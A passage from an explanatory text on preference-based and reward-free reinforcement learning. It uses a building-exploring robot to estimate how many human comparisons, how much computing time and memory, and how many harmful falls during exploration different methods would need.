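An earlier method by Pacchiano and others needs the first amount of both. Exploring first removes the S²Ad term from the person's workload, because nobody has to judge anything while the robot learns where its actions lead. With five features and ε = 0.5, that term contributes 32,000 in the 20-room building and 320 million in one with 2,000 rooms.

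The factor κ is a serious problem because it grows like e^R, where R is the maximum total reward of an episode. For the robot, R is 10 and κ is about 22,000, so the formula gives 49 billion comparisons. If one episode's reward is 10 higher than another's, the person picks the worse episode only about once in 22,000 times, so it is hard to tell from the answers whether the difference is 9 or 10.

Zhan and colleagues therefore also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state. The exponent is then the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If that is 1, κ is about 5 and the same formula gives about 2,600 comparisons. But the person has to judge how well the best possible policy could do after each action, which is much harder than saying which of two recordings looks better.

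Neither count includes the computing time for step 2. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that choosing the pair of policies is computationally intractable even in small environments. Their method instead draws a random reward guess, with more randomness in directions where the comparisons leave more doubt, and plans for that guess with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The method needs about κd³/ε² comparisons, or 11 million for the robot.

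This method is an extreme case of reuse because it plans for a new reward guess in every round. Its 11 million guesses are far more than the 20 that justify a reward-free stage. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues agree that a reward-free algorithm would be efficient here in theory. In practice, most systems improve a policy directly for one reward at a time, and whether reward-free exploration can replace that approach remains open.

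A second version selects the most informative pairs and collects comparisons in large batches, so people can work in parallel. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed about as well as a learner given the true reward, and it needed far fewer comparisons than the version that collected them in every round. The comparisons in this test came from the task's built-in reward, not from people.

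### Planning, memory and harm

For a small building, computing time hardly matters. Planning once in the learned model takes about HS²A = 16,000 multiplications. RF-Express does a similar calculation after every episode, for a total of about 10¹¹ multiplications. A computer doing ten billion per second finishes these in ten seconds. In a building with 2,000 rooms, each calculation is 10,000 times larger and there are 10,000 times as many episodes, so the same computer would need about 30 years. Updating the exploration policy less often would reduce the computing time, but the robot would probably need more episodes.

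Memory grows more slowly. The model has up to 16,000 transition probabilities for the robot and 160 million for the larger building, while a cloned policy stores only one action per room and step. When the environment is linear in known features, Zhan and colleagues need no transition model because they estimate each policy's average features directly from the recorded episodes. The number of episodes required does not depend on S, but it grows at least as fast as d⁵.

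Most importantly, sample counts leave out harm. They count every episode equally, but reward-free exploration sends the robot to places that an expert would avoid. Suppose one move at step 3 takes the robot over the edge of a staircase, and the robot can always reach that edge in time. Under Ridel and Cohen's ideal covering policy, no other policy can make a given move more than 800 times as often as the covering policy does. The covering policy must therefore go over the edge in at least one episode in 800, which is 8,000 falls in 6.4 million episodes. A good expert would never fall, and a clone would fall only after straying from the expert's path.

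*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) adds a limit on harm that must hold, with high probability, in every exploration episode. A learner that starts with no information about the environment cannot guarantee zero violations, so the method assumes the agent already has a safe baseline policy.

Cloning the demonstrations might supply that baseline. But even with 4,000 demonstrations, the robot's clone may enter an unrecorded room in up to 5% of episodes, and it acts arbitrarily there. The designer also has to define the harm before exploration begins, which means writing down part of the reward that the demonstrations were supposed to replace. The recordings are little help with this, since an expert may avoid a room because it is dangerous or just because it is out of the way.
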